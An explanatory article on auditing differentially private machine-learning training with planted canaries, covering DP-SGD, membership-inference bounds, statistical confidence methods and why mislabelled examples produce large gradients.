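# Canaries in differential privacy auditing: why mislabelled examples produce large gradients and how they test privacy bounds

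## What does differential privacy promise, and what is a canary audit?

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee about computations on personal data. It bounds how much the result can depend on any one person's record, so someone who studies the result learns little about whether that record was included. The computation has to be random, which in practice means deliberately adding noise. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith published the definition in 2006. The US Census Bureau used a version of it for the 2020 census, and researchers have adapted it for training machine-learning models on data that may include medical images or private email.

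A canary audit is an experimental check on that guarantee. The auditor plants a known example, called the canary, in the training data, trains the model, and then tries to tell from the outcome whether the canary was in the data. An auditor who succeeds more often than the theorem allows has found an error, such as a mistake in the proof or a bug in the code. If the auditor succeeds less often, the result is harder to interpret, because the training may be more private than the proof shows or the canary may have been a poor one.

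### The guarantee and what it allows an attacker

Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one example. In the convention of Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, one of the two contains an example that the other lacks. A randomised training algorithm M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible results,

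Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

S can be any collection of outcomes, such as all models that label a particular photograph "cat". Adding or removing one example can raise the probability of S to at most e^ε times its original value, plus a small allowance δ. Abadi and colleagues describe δ as the probability with which the plain ε guarantee may fail, and prefer it to be smaller than one divided by the number of examples.

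In membership inference, an attacker has a trained model and one example, and guesses whether the example was in the training data. The attacker usually computes a score, such as the negative of the model's loss on the example (the loss measures how badly the model's output fits the label), and guesses "in" when the score is above a threshold. This works because models tend to fit the examples they trained on slightly better. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of included examples that the attacker correctly flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of excluded examples that the attacker wrongly flags.

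The link to ε takes one step. Whatever rule the attacker uses, there is some set of models that lead to the guess "in". Call that set S. The TPR is the probability that training with the example produces a model in S, and the FPR is the probability that training without it does. The definition then reads

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

Since the definition covers every S, it covers every attack, including those not yet invented. Applying the same argument to the guess "out" gives a second limit, which matters when ε is large. With δ = 0, the TPR is at most 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − FPR). The table below combines the two limits, and *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (Terada, Ito and colleagues, 2026) writes them as a single curve. If half of the candidate examples were in the training data, a guess of "in" is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). The table's last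 column uses this formula, which comes from *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Kulynych and Honkela, 2026).

| ε (with δ = 0) | Highest TPR at 0.01% FPR | Highest TPR at 1% FPR | Highest share of correct "in" guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 2.7% | 73% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 55% | 98.2% |
| 8 | 30% | 99.97% | 99.97% |

A guarantee of ε = 1 is therefore restrictive, because an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of non-members can correctly flag fewer than 3% of members. At ε = 8, an attacker could be right almost every time without violating the inequality.

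A guarantee can permit such an attack even if none exists, because the pair (ε, δ) leaves out some information about how much privacy a mechanism provides. In *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) computed the limit for one realistic training run from its actual noise and found that at an FPR of 10%, no attack can have a TPR above 61%. The limit calculated from only the run's ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ would have been 99.95%. Similarly, the Census Bureau reported ε = 19.61 for its redistricting data, which by itself rules out almost nothing. Terada and colleagues worked back to the original guarantee and found that at an FPR of 1%, it restricts an attacker as much as a plain ε of about 4.25 would.

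### How private training works

A neural network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. The gradient for a training example is a vector with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss on that example changes as that parameter changes. Ordinary training, called stochastic gradient descent, averages the gradients of a few examples, moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction to reduce the loss, and repeats this thousands of times. An example with a longer gradient contributes more to the step, and ordinary training does not limit that contribution.

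DP-SGD, the private version, adds a limit and some noise. In the form that Abadi and colleagues gave it, each step runs as follows.

1. Sample a batch, picking each of the N training examples independently with the same small probability q.
2. Compute the gradient g of each example in the batch separately.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C, the clipping norm, by multiplying it by min(1, C/‖g‖), where ‖g‖ is the length of g.
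4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry of the sum. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
6. Divide by the expected batch size and update the parameters with the result.

The recipe has lasted: *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) sets out essentially the same update ten years later.

Suppose C = 1 and σ = 4. Clipping leaves a gradient of length 0.3 unchanged and shortens one of length 50 to length 1, keeping its direction. One example can therefore shift the sum by at most 1, and the noise along the direction of that shift has a standard deviation of 4. Privacy depends on the ratio of these two numbers, which is 1/σ for any value of C.

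A shift that small is hard to detect in one step, but the evidence accumulates over the many steps of training. Calculating the total privacy loss is called privacy accounting, and the result depends heavily on the mathematical method used. For 10,000 steps with q = 1%, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, Abadi and colleagues obtained ε ≈ 9.34 from the best general theorem then available and ε ≈ 1.26 from their own new method. The algorithm and the noise were identical in both cases. Only the proof had improved, which left open how much further a better proof could lower ε.

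### Why the proof assumes the worst

Clipping guarantees only that an example's gradient has length at most C. The actual length depends on the example, the rest of the data and the current parameters. But the definition of differential privacy covers every pair of neighbouring datasets, however unrealistic. In some pair, the extra example may contribute a gradient of length C every time the algorithm samples it, while the other examples do nothing to obscure it. A proof that assumed a more favourable case would not hold for that pair. The theoretical ε is therefore the ε for an example whose gradient has length C at every step that includes it.

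The proof also assumes that the attacker sees every noisy update, although most developers release only the finished model. Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) explain in *Adversary Instantiation* that differential privacy must cover all datasets by definition, but nothing in the definition requires the updates to be public. The proof treats them as public because the known way to analyse DP-SGD on a deep network was to bound the privacy loss of each step and then combine the bounds, which amounts to showing the attacker every update. For convex models, a simpler class in which every local minimum of the loss is also a global minimum, a direct analysis of the final model exists and gives a substantially stronger guarantee.

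Ordinary data in an ordinary training run may therefore be much safer than ε suggests. Developers have justified very weak guarantees by hoping this is true, and the claim needs testing.

### Measuring from below

A proof gives an upper bound on the true privacy loss, ε, while an attack gives a lower bound, because a small ε rules out a TPR that is high relative to the FPR. The next section derives the formulas for calculating the empirical ε from the two rates.

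In a typical first audit, Nasr and colleagues trained models with a theoretical ε of 4 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with or without one extra ordinary photograph. They then used the loss to guess whether the extra photograph had been included. Over 1,000 trials, the TPR was 1.7% and the FPR 0.2%. These rates, after an allowance for chance, showed that ε was at least 0.31. The gap between 0.31 and 4 could mean either that the proof is too pessimistic or that the attack is weak, and we can't tell which from this number alone.

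Attacks cannot establish an upper bound on privacy loss. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, compare auditing to cryptanalysis, or trying to break ciphers. Failed attacks build some confidence in a cipher and successful ones expose its limits, but nobody can anticipate every future attack.

An auditor can strengthen the attack, mainly by using canaries. A canary is an example or gradient that the auditor inserts into training and later tries to detect. The auditor decides at random whether to include each canary, and so can check every guess about whether it was included. The auditor also chooses the canary, which is fair because the guarantee is supposed to hold for any example. *Detectability without Interference* (Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues, 2026) describes canaries as data points intentionally designed to maximise detectable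 leakage. Auditors routinely use mislabelled canaries, which are ordinary inputs with deliberately wrong labels, because the model's large error on them produces a large gradient. Other canaries include blank images and inputs tailored by an optimisation procedure.

### Three levels of access

How much an audit finds depends on what the auditor is allowed to insert and observe. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) uses three levels of access, and most later experiments fit one of them.

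At the most powerful level, the auditor inserts gradients directly and sees every update. The auditor chooses a vector of length C, called a gradient canary, which doesn't come from any training example. The auditor adds it to the batch's gradient sum, either at every step or at randomly chosen steps, and checks each noisy result for traces of it. This setting matches the one in the proof almost exactly.

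In the next weaker setting, the auditor still sees every update but can insert only training examples. The current model determines the gradient of such an input canary, so the gradient may be shorter than C or resemble those of the other data. This setting is close to federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model and can observe its updates.

The last level is the most realistic and the least favourable to the auditor. The auditor inserts an example before training starts and sees only the final model or its outputs. Auditors call this a black-box audit, and they call the two levels above it white-box because the auditor sees the updates during training. An auditor who has all the final model's parameters but saw none of the updates is still doing a black-box audit in this sense.

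### Where canaries came from

The name "canary" refers to the birds that miners took underground to warn them of gas. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) introduced the term for language models in *The Secret Sharer*. They inserted a sentence with a random nine-digit number, "The random number is 281265017", into a small collection of financial news, trained a model on it, and compared that number with the billion others they could have inserted. The model gave the inserted number the highest probability. From this rank they computed a measure called exposure, which is about 30 bits when the inserted number ranks first among a billion. Exposure is still used for language models, for example in *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026).

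Carlini and colleagues also tried DP-SGD as a defence. Without it, they estimated exposure at 31 and could extract the number from the model. In every run with their main private training method, exposure stayed between about 1 and 3, even when the noise was so slight that the theoretical ε was a billion. This was an early sign of a wide gap between proved and measured privacy loss. But they planted only one kind of secret, which they did not design to be hard to hide, and exposure does not give a lower bound on ε.

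Jagielski and colleagues supplied the lower bound in 2020. They planted one to eight copies of a crafted canary, which they called a poisoning point, and gave it the label to which a trained model assigned the lowest probability. They compared hundreds of models trained with the copies to hundreds trained without them. On a dataset of shopping records, with a theoretical ε of 4, the canary gave a lower bound of 0.46, compared with 0.04 from membership inference on ordinary examples.

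A year later, Nasr and colleagues tested the same algorithm against six attackers of increasing power. The weakest could only query the finished model, while the strongest chose the gradients and the entire dataset and watched every update. The strongest attacker's lower bound matched the theoretical ε, so no proof can reduce that ε without new assumptions. Weaker attackers, who could only plant one example and look at the final model, produced lower bounds far below ε.

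## How does spotting a canary become a number for privacy loss?

A correct guess about one canary in one model proves almost nothing, because a coin toss is right half the time. Differential privacy limits probabilities, so the auditor has to estimate them. The direct way is to repeat the whole training run many times, which is called a multi-run audit.

### Counting guesses over many models

The auditor fixes a training set D and a canary, and then proceeds as follows.

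1. Train n models on D and another n models on D plus the canary, with new noise and newly sampled batches in every run.
2. Compute the canary's score, usually its negative loss, on each of the 2n models.
3. Choose a threshold, and guess "in" for every model whose score reaches it.
4. Count the detections among the models trained with the canary and the false alarms among the rest.

Dividing the two counts by n gives estimates of the TPR and the FPR. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model that has memorised a canary's wrong label has a much lower loss on that canary than a model that never saw it.

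The runs are independent, so each count follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. When an audit tests many canaries in a single model, the results are not independent, so the audit needs a different theorem.

### The lower bound

Solving the inequality TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ for ε gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

The same argument for the guess "out" gives ε ≥ ln((TNR − δ) / FNR). TNR = 1 − FPR is the share of excluded canaries that the auditor correctly calls "out", and FNR = 1 − TPR is the share of included canaries that the auditor wrongly calls "out". *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) takes the larger of the two lower bounds, or zero if neither is positive. If the auditor planted k copies of the canary, the privacy guarantee for the group is weaker, and with δ = 0 the logarithm can be as large as kε. Jagielski and colleagues therefore divide the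 logarithm by k.

Modi and colleagues define the true ε as the largest value of this logarithm over all pairs of neighbouring datasets and all sets of outcomes. An audit, however, tries only one dataset, one canary and one threshold.

Suppose the auditor trains 1,000 models in each group and gets 200 detections and 10 false alarms. The TPR is 20%, the FPR is 1%, and the raw estimate of ε is ln(20) ≈ 3.0. But this estimate could be too high by chance. If the true FPR were 1.5%, about 12% of such audits would still produce 10 or fewer false alarms.

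Jagielski and colleagues allowed for luck by replacing the raw rates with Clopper-Pearson limits, a statistical method from 1934. The upper limit for the FPR is the highest rate at which 10 or fewer false alarms would still have a probability of at least 2.5%. For x events in n runs, it is the 97.5% quantile of a Beta(x + 1, n − x) distribution. The lower limit for the TPR is the lowest rate at which 200 or more detections would still have a probability of at least 2.5%. Each limit is wrong at most 2.5% of the time, so both are right at least 95% of the time, and the bound becomes

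empirical ε = ln((lower limit for TPR − δ) / upper limit for FPR).

In the example, the limits are 17.6% and 1.83%. Their ratio is about 9.6, which gives an empirical ε of about 2.3 for any small δ, such as 10⁻⁵. The formula for "out" guesses gives an ε of less than 0.2, because this attack misses most of the canaries.

The 95% confidence level accounts only for chance variation in the training runs. If the auditor repeated the entire audit many times, at most 5% of the bounds would exceed the true ε. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025), a review of the auditing literature, describes Clopper-Pearson limits as a popular choice and lists several audits that reported no confidence interval.

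### The ceiling set by the number of models

Suppose a canary is detected 1,000 times out of 1,000 with no false alarms. The raw formula would give an infinite ε. The Clopper-Pearson limits are 99.63% for the TPR and 0.37% for the FPR, so the empirical ε is 5.6. This is the highest 95% bound that any canary can give by this method with 1,000 models in each group. Jagielski and colleagues calculated a ceiling of 4.54 for 500 models in each group and 99% confidence.

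The ceiling rises only with the logarithm of the number of models.

| Models in each group | Highest possible empirical ε at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.6 |
| 10,000 | 7.9 |

An auditor with a perfect canary would have to train about 11,000 models in each group to confirm a theoretical ε of 8. An empirical ε of 5.5 may therefore mean only that the auditor trained too few models.

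### Bayesian intervals

Part of the loss comes from treating the TPR and the FPR separately. The Clopper-Pearson bound assumes that both are at their unfavourable limits, which is less likely than either one being there. *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2022) estimates the two rates jointly instead.

The Bayesian method starts from a Beta(½, ½) prior for each error rate, a standard choice meant to carry little information. After x errors in n runs, the distribution for that rate becomes Beta(x + ½, n − x + ½). Multiplying the distributions for the FPR and the FNR gives a joint probability distribution over pairs of rates. Each value of ε is consistent with only some pairs, and the total probability of those pairs is the probability that the privacy loss shown by this attack is at most ε. The lower end of a 90% credible interval is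 the ε at which this probability reaches 5%.

In a worked example with 200 runs, the attack detected the canary in 65 of the 100 runs that included it and falsely reported it in 25 of the 100 that did not. Calculating separate intervals for the two rates gave a range for ε of 0.295 to 1.489, while the joint calculation gave 0.522 to 1.268. On text and image classifiers, the joint intervals were 34% to 40% narrower than those from Clopper-Pearson limits. In a simulation of an attack with 60% accuracy, estimating ε to within 0.15 took about 1,500 samples with Clopper-Pearson limits and just over 500 with the joint method.

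The upper end of such an interval applies only to the attack the auditor used. The lower end reflects a belief that depends on the prior and, unlike a Clopper-Pearson bound, carries no guarantee about how often repeated audits would overshoot. *Tight Auditing* notes that this difference may make comparisons between the two methods slightly unfair.

### Trade-off curves and Gaussian differential privacy

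The auditor can gain much more by using what they know about the noise. An algorithm's trade-off curve plots the lowest FNR any attack can achieve at each FPR, and a higher curve means more privacy. An (ε, δ) guarantee ensures only that the curve never falls below two straight lines, FNR = 1 − δ − e^ε · FPR and FNR = e^(−ε)(1 − δ − FPR). The curve may touch those lines at a few points and lie well above them elsewhere.

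For Gaussian noise the curve has a known shape. Suppose the score follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 when the canary is absent, and one with mean μ and variance 1 when it is present. Write Φ(x) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With a threshold t, the FPR is 1 − Φ(t) and the FNR is Φ(t − μ). So t = Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) and t − μ = Φ⁻¹(FNR), and subtracting one from the other gives

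μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) − Φ⁻¹(FNR).

An algorithm satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy, or μ-GDP, if telling neighbouring datasets apart from its output is never easier than telling these two normal distributions apart. To get a lower bound on μ, the auditor puts the upper Clopper-Pearson limits for the FPR and the FNR into the formula. The conversion to (ε, δ) is exact:

δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

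The auditor fixes δ and solves for ε numerically. At δ = 10⁻⁵, μ = 1 corresponds to an ε of about 4.4.

In the example with 200 detections and 10 false alarms, the upper limits are 1.83% for the FPR and 82.4% for the FNR. These limits give μ ≥ 1.16, which converts to ε ≥ 5.2 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The direct formula gave ε ≥ 2.3 from the same 2,000 models.

For example, a single number released with Gaussian noise, calibrated so that ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵, has a μ of about 0.27. At an FPR of 23%, the best possible TPR is about 32%, and for these rates the direct formula gives an ε of only about 0.3. The estimate is low, even though the attack is optimal, because this part of the curve lies far from the straight lines for ε = 1. The direct formula gives 1 only at an extreme threshold, which flags about 16 in 100,000 scores with the canary and about 6 in 100,000 without it. An auditor with a few thousand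 scores will probably see none beyond that threshold, and needs an enormous sample to estimate the two rates precisely.

The Gaussian formula gives the same μ at every threshold, so the auditor can measure μ from common outcomes and use it to calculate the probabilities of rare ones. Nasr and colleagues compared the two formulas on DP-SGD in a worst-case setting where the auditor sees every update. The direct formula needed 100 million observations to match the theoretical ε, but the Gaussian formula came close with 1,000. Each observation is the score from one noisy update, so a single training run supplies many.

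Nasr and colleagues also tested both improvements together. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 with a theoretical ε of 8, the direct formula gave bounds of 3.63 with Clopper-Pearson limits and 5.07 with Bayesian intervals. Using the trade-off curve of the actual noise raised these bounds to 5.80 and 7.09. The curve also makes the highest possible bound much higher, at 44 with 1,000 models in each group and Bayesian intervals.

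### What is lost if the curve is not Gaussian

The Gaussian curve is exact for one step of DP-SGD when the canary is in every batch and the auditor measures how far the noisy update goes in the direction of the canary's gradient, because that score is the canary's contribution plus Gaussian noise. But there is no proof that the loss of a finished neural network follows a Gaussian distribution, whether or not the network was trained on the canary.

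If the assumption is false, the audit can overstate ε. Consider randomised response, an old survey technique in which each person answers a yes-or-no question truthfully with probability 73% and otherwise gives the opposite answer. It satisfies plain differential privacy with ε = 1. An attacker who assumes each answer is true has a TPR of 73% and an FPR of 27%, which gives μ = 1.23. This bound on μ is correct, because no algorithm with a smaller μ permits those rates. But converting it to ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ gives about 5.6, so a correct algorithm would appear to far exceed its guaranteed ε of 1. The error arises because the conversion assumes the rare outcomes of a Gaussian curve, which randomised response does not have.

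The audit can also understate privacy loss. Koskela and Mohammadi (2024), in *Auditing Differential Privacy Guarantees Using Density Estimation*, examined a canary that enters only a quarter of the batches. The score then comes from a mixture of two normal distributions, and the estimate of μ depends on the threshold. The largest estimates required such a low FPR that 100,000 scores from each group were not enough to come close to the true μ of about 2.5.

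One remedy is to replace the Gaussian curve with the correct one. Nasr and colleagues did this for sampled batches, computing the curve with the same numerical accounting that gives the theoretical ε. This works only if the correct curve is known. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) audits training that shuffles the data into batches instead of sampling each batch at random. No tight curve is known for shuffling, so the paper keeps the direct formula.

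Koskela and Mohammadi use histograms of the scores, without assuming a trade-off curve. They sort each group's scores into the same bins and calculate the share in each bin, p_j for one group and q_j for the other. For any ε, they estimate the δ that the algorithm needs by adding up p_j − e^ε · q_j over the bins where this is positive. Binning discards information, so with unlimited data the method cannot overstate δ. An audit with one threshold is the special case of two bins. With 100,000 scores from each group, they accurately recovered the trade-off curve of the mixture without any information about the noise or the sampling rate.

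The histogram's confidence guarantee is much weaker than its estimates. For k bins and n scores in each group, the auditor must subtract at least (1 + e^ε) · √(k/n) from the estimated δ. With 10 bins, 100,000 scores and ε = 1, this correction is 0.037, thousands of times larger than a typical δ of 10⁻⁵. An auditor can therefore use a histogram to show that a Gaussian curve fits badly, but not to certify an ε at the δ values developers report.

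*Optimal Guarantees for Auditing Rényi Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2026) avoids thresholds in another way. It estimates the Rényi divergence, which measures the difference between the two distributions by averaging a power of their probability ratio. The power depends on α > 1, which the auditor chooses. The auditor then subtracts ln(20)/(α − 1), which is 3.0 for α = 2 and 0.33 for α = 10, from the estimate to get a lower limit on the divergence with 95% confidence. An upper limit would need further assumptions about the distributions.

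### Choosing the threshold

These threshold bounds all assume that the auditor chose the threshold without looking at the scores used to compute the bound, but many auditors have tried every threshold and reported the largest bound. Each threshold's bound has a 5% chance of being too high, and picking the largest makes it more likely that the reported bound is too high.

In *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026) measured how often this error occurs, using simulations with a known true μ and 10,000 audits for each setting. When the best threshold was chosen on the same scores used to compute the bound, up to 19.4% of the supposed 95% bounds exceeded the true value. The share rose with more data. For μ = 2, it was 1.8% with 100 scores in each group, 8.9% with 1,000 and 19.4% with 10,000. At the highest rate, an auditor would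 wrongly conclude that almost one in five correct implementations broke their privacy guarantee, instead of at most one in twenty.

Nasr and colleagues acknowledged that such bounds are technically invalid, but pointed out that with Gaussian scores and enough observations, every threshold gives the same μ. Dorseuil and colleagues reply that this is true of the underlying distributions but not of a finite sample, where the best threshold is best partly by chance.

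An auditor can validly choose the threshold in several ways. *Practical Auditing of Differentially Private Graph Release Mechanisms* (2026) selects the threshold on one set of samples and computes the bound on a new set. An auditor can also list m thresholds in advance and divide the permitted 5% error among them. *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) does this, taking its list from separate calibration runs. A third option is the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which covers every threshold at once by adding the same margin to each error rate.

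In the example with 1,000 models in each group, the TPR is 20% and the FPR is 1% at the chosen threshold. These methods give the following bounds from the direct formula.

| How the auditor chose the threshold | Empirical ε at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Fixed before training | 2.3 |
| Chosen on half of the models, bound computed on the other half | 2.0 |
| Best of 100 thresholds listed in advance | 1.8 |
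| Any threshold, with the uniform margin | 1.1 |

The uniform margin weakens the bound here because it adds 4.3 percentage points to an FPR of 1%. It weakens the bound less when both error rates are moderate, as they can be with the Gaussian formula.

Dorseuil and colleagues suggest another method as a default. The auditor splits the scores into five parts, chooses a threshold on one part and computes a bound on the other four, then repeats this for each remaining part. The auditor allows each bound only a fifth of the total error and reports the largest of the five. The auditor must also choose a method before seeing the scores, because reporting the best of several valid bounds reintroduces the same bias.

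Some recent work reports μ as an estimate without trying to certify a bound. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, use it to compare how much language models memorise, mostly when trained without differential privacy. They take the largest μ over all thresholds except the most extreme, where noise dominates. They also add half a count to each tally to keep μ finite, so perfect detection with 3,000 canaries inserted and 3,000 withheld gives μ = 7.17. An estimate like this is reasonable for ranking models, but it is not evidence that an implementation has broken its privacy guarantee.

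The choice of threshold affects several well-known results. Jagielski and colleagues chose their threshold on separate models, so their bounds were valid, and the five-part method raised them by up to 40%. When Dorseuil and colleagues reproduced the 2023 audit by Nasr and colleagues, choosing the best threshold on the same scores gave an average bound of 6.83 for a theoretical ε of 8, while the best valid method gave 5.38. For a theoretical ε of 1, the bound fell from 0.54 to 0.04. Part of the drop occurs because the corrections are overcautious. In the simulations, the valid methods' bounds exceeded the true value in fewer than 0.5% of audits, although 5% was allowed. A tighter valid method would probably recover some of the difference.

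## Why does a wrong label produce a large gradient?

An audit succeeds when a canary shifts the score noticeably, and in DP-SGD that shift begins with the canary's gradient. An auditor can easily make this gradient large by mislabelling an ordinary example, such as labelling a photograph of a cat "lorry". The more confident the model is that the photograph shows a cat, the larger the gradient.

### From the label to the weights

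A classifier computes one number for each class k, called a logit and written z_k. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K)).

The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labelled class c:

L = −ln p_c = −z_c + ln(e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K)).

Now differentiate L with respect to each logit z_k. The logarithm of the sum contributes p_k for every class, and −z_c contributes −1 for the labelled class only. Let p be the vector of probabilities and y the vector with a 1 for the labelled class and 0 for all others. The gradient at the output is then

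∂L/∂z = p − y.

The model's error is its prediction minus the label, p − y. Its length, ‖p − y‖, cannot exceed √2, about 1.41, and approaches that limit as the model becomes certain of one class while the label names another.

Ignoring constant terms, the last layer computes the logits as z = Wa, where W is a matrix of weights and a is the vector of activations from the previous layer. The gradient for the weight that connects activation j to class k is (p_k − y_k) · a_j. The squares of these products add up to ‖p − y‖² · ‖a‖², so the last layer's gradient has length ‖p − y‖ · ‖a‖, and the label affects only ‖p − y‖.

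Backpropagation carries the error p − y to earlier layers. The last layer passes back Wᵀ(p − y), which measures how the loss responds to each activation, and each earlier layer multiplies what it receives by its own slopes and weights before passing it back. Each operation is linear in the error, so the gradient for the whole network is Jᵀ(p − y), where J holds the derivative of each logit with respect to each parameter. J depends only on the image and the current parameters. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) derive this form in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* and point out that a wrong label influences the gradient only through p − y.

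The length of the full gradient is not exactly proportional to ‖p − y‖, because J stretches some errors more than others. *BERT on a Data Diet* (2022) derives approximate proportionality by assuming that the gradients of the logits are perpendicular and equally long. The formula for the last layer holds without this assumption.

### A ten-class example

Suppose a model gives the true class of a photograph a probability of 0.99 and divides the remaining 0.01 equally among nine other classes. With the right label, the error is −0.01 for the true class and about 0.001 for each of the others, and its length is 0.011. With a wrong label, the error is 0.99 for the true class and −0.999 for the labelled one, and its length is 1.41. For the same photograph and model, the wrong label makes the error 133 times longer.

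If the activations have length 10, the last layer's gradient has length 0.105 with the right label and 14.1 with the wrong one. DP-SGD with C = 1 leaves the first gradient unchanged and scales the second down to length 1. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of confidence, using only the last layer's gradient.

| Probability given to the true class | ‖p − y‖, right label | ‖p − y‖, wrong label | Clipped gradient, right label | Clipped gradient, wrong label |
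|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (uniform) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.53 | 1.08 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.105 | 1.34 | 1 | 1 |
| 99% | 0.011 | 1.41 | 0.105 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 1.41 | 0.011 | 1 |

An untrained model that gives every class 10% makes the same size of error whatever the label is. By the time it gives the correct class 99%, the error for a wrong label has grown by only about half, from 0.95 to 1.41, while the error for the right label has shrunk ninetyfold. The contrast therefore arises mostly because the gradients of correctly labelled examples shrink as the model learns to classify them. Clipping delays the contrast further. Even at 90% confidence, the correctly labelled photograph's gradient is slightly longer than the clipping norm of 1, so clipping shortens both versions' gradients to the same length.

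### How the contrast grows during training

Liu and colleagues proved a version of this for a simple linear classifier that separates two clusters of points, some of them with random labels. At the start, all examples have errors of similar size, and most labels are right, so the total gradient points roughly towards the correct solution. As the classifier improves, the errors shrink on correctly labelled points and grow on wrongly labelled ones. *Mitigating Noisy Supervision Using Synthetic Samples with Soft Labels* (2024) describes the same sequence in deep networks trained on data with many wrong labels, where the mislabelled examples eventually dominate the total gradient. A single canary among 50,000 photographs won't dominate the total gradient, but it doesn't need to, because a privacy audit compares the canary's own gradient with C and the noise.

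Muthu Selva Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, show how quickly ordinary gradients shrink with training. They measured the average length of the clipped gradients at the first step of DP-SGD on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The average was 1.00 with random starting weights and 0.51 after five passes of ordinary training on separate digits. They were looking for starting weights that make a canary easier to detect.

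During the first steps from random weights, a mislabelled canary's gradient is therefore not much longer than a correctly labelled example's. The difference is larger from the first step if the model already classifies well, as it may after training on public data. The difference disappears if the model learns the wrong label, because p then moves towards y.

### Why only a gradient of length C uses the full allowance

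DP-SGD adds noise with standard deviation σC, however long the gradients actually are. Suppose a canary's clipped gradient has length ℓ and the attacker knows everything else in the batch. Along the direction of that gradient, the canary shifts the noisy sum by ℓ, so one step has a μ of ℓ/(σC). Nasr and colleagues use the rule that steps with μ₁ and μ₂ combine to √(μ₁² + μ₂²). Over T identical steps, the total is

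μ = √T · ℓ / (σC).

With σ = 20, 400 steps and every example in every batch, a gradient of length C gives μ = 20/20 = 1, the theoretical limit for this algorithm. When the photograph has the right label and the model assigns that label 99% confidence, μ is 0.105. The table adds two variations on this example.

| Canary | μ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Highest TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label, C = 1 | 1 | 4.4 | 9.2% |
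| Right label, C = 1 | 0.105 | 0.36 | 1.3% |
| Right label, C = 1, clipped for the first 100 steps and 0.105 long afterwards | 0.51 | 2.0 | 3.5% |
| Wrong label, C = 20 | 0.70 | 2.9 | 5.2% |

These figures cover only the last layer and, except in the third row, hold the gradient fixed for all 400 steps, although real gradients change from step to step. They are also based on an attacker who sees every update and can subtract the other examples' gradients exactly, while most attackers know far less.

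The third row is closer to how an ordinary example behaves. Its gradient is at the clipping norm for only a quarter of the run, but because the squares of μ add up, those 100 steps account for nearly all of its privacy loss. An ordinary photograph that the model learns slowly can therefore leak a good deal even if its label is unchanged.

In the last row, even the wrong label produces a gradient shorter than C. The gradient's length is still 14.1, but the noise is now calibrated to a length of 20.

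Experiments support this dependence on C. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (2023) reports attacks that try to rebuild a training example from a private training run. DP-SGD clipped every gradient at C = 0.1, but at C = 1 some gradients were shorter than C, and those examples were harder to reconstruct. Muthu Selva Annamalai and De Cristofaro used a blank image as the canary and found more leakage at C = 0.1 and C = 1 than at C = 10. They attribute the lower leakage at C = 10 partly to the extra noise, which also made the models less accurate, so gradient length may not be the only cause.

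Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Membership*, compared several canaries while retraining the last layer of an image classifier on 500 CIFAR-10 photographs. As C increased, a mislabelled canary weakened less than a specially crafted image or a natural photograph chosen to stand out. They concluded that the canaries least sensitive to training settings have steady gradients with lengths near C. Their audit replaced one record with another instead of adding one, so its ε values can't be compared with those above.

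### What clipping removes and what it keeps

Clipping shortens any gradient longer than C to length C, so lengthening a canary's gradient helps only at steps where it would otherwise be shorter than C. This limits what an auditor can gain from methods that optimise an image for gradient length alone, such as "Gradient Max", which *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) tests.

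Clipping doesn't change a gradient's direction, so a clipped canary still pushes the model towards the wrong answer, as far as DP-SGD allows any single example to push it. In the last layer, the step for a cat image mislabelled as a lorry lowers the score for "cat" and raises the score for "lorry" on any image with similar activations. The step for the correctly labelled version pushes these scores the other way. At 99% confidence, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients is −0.74, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions.

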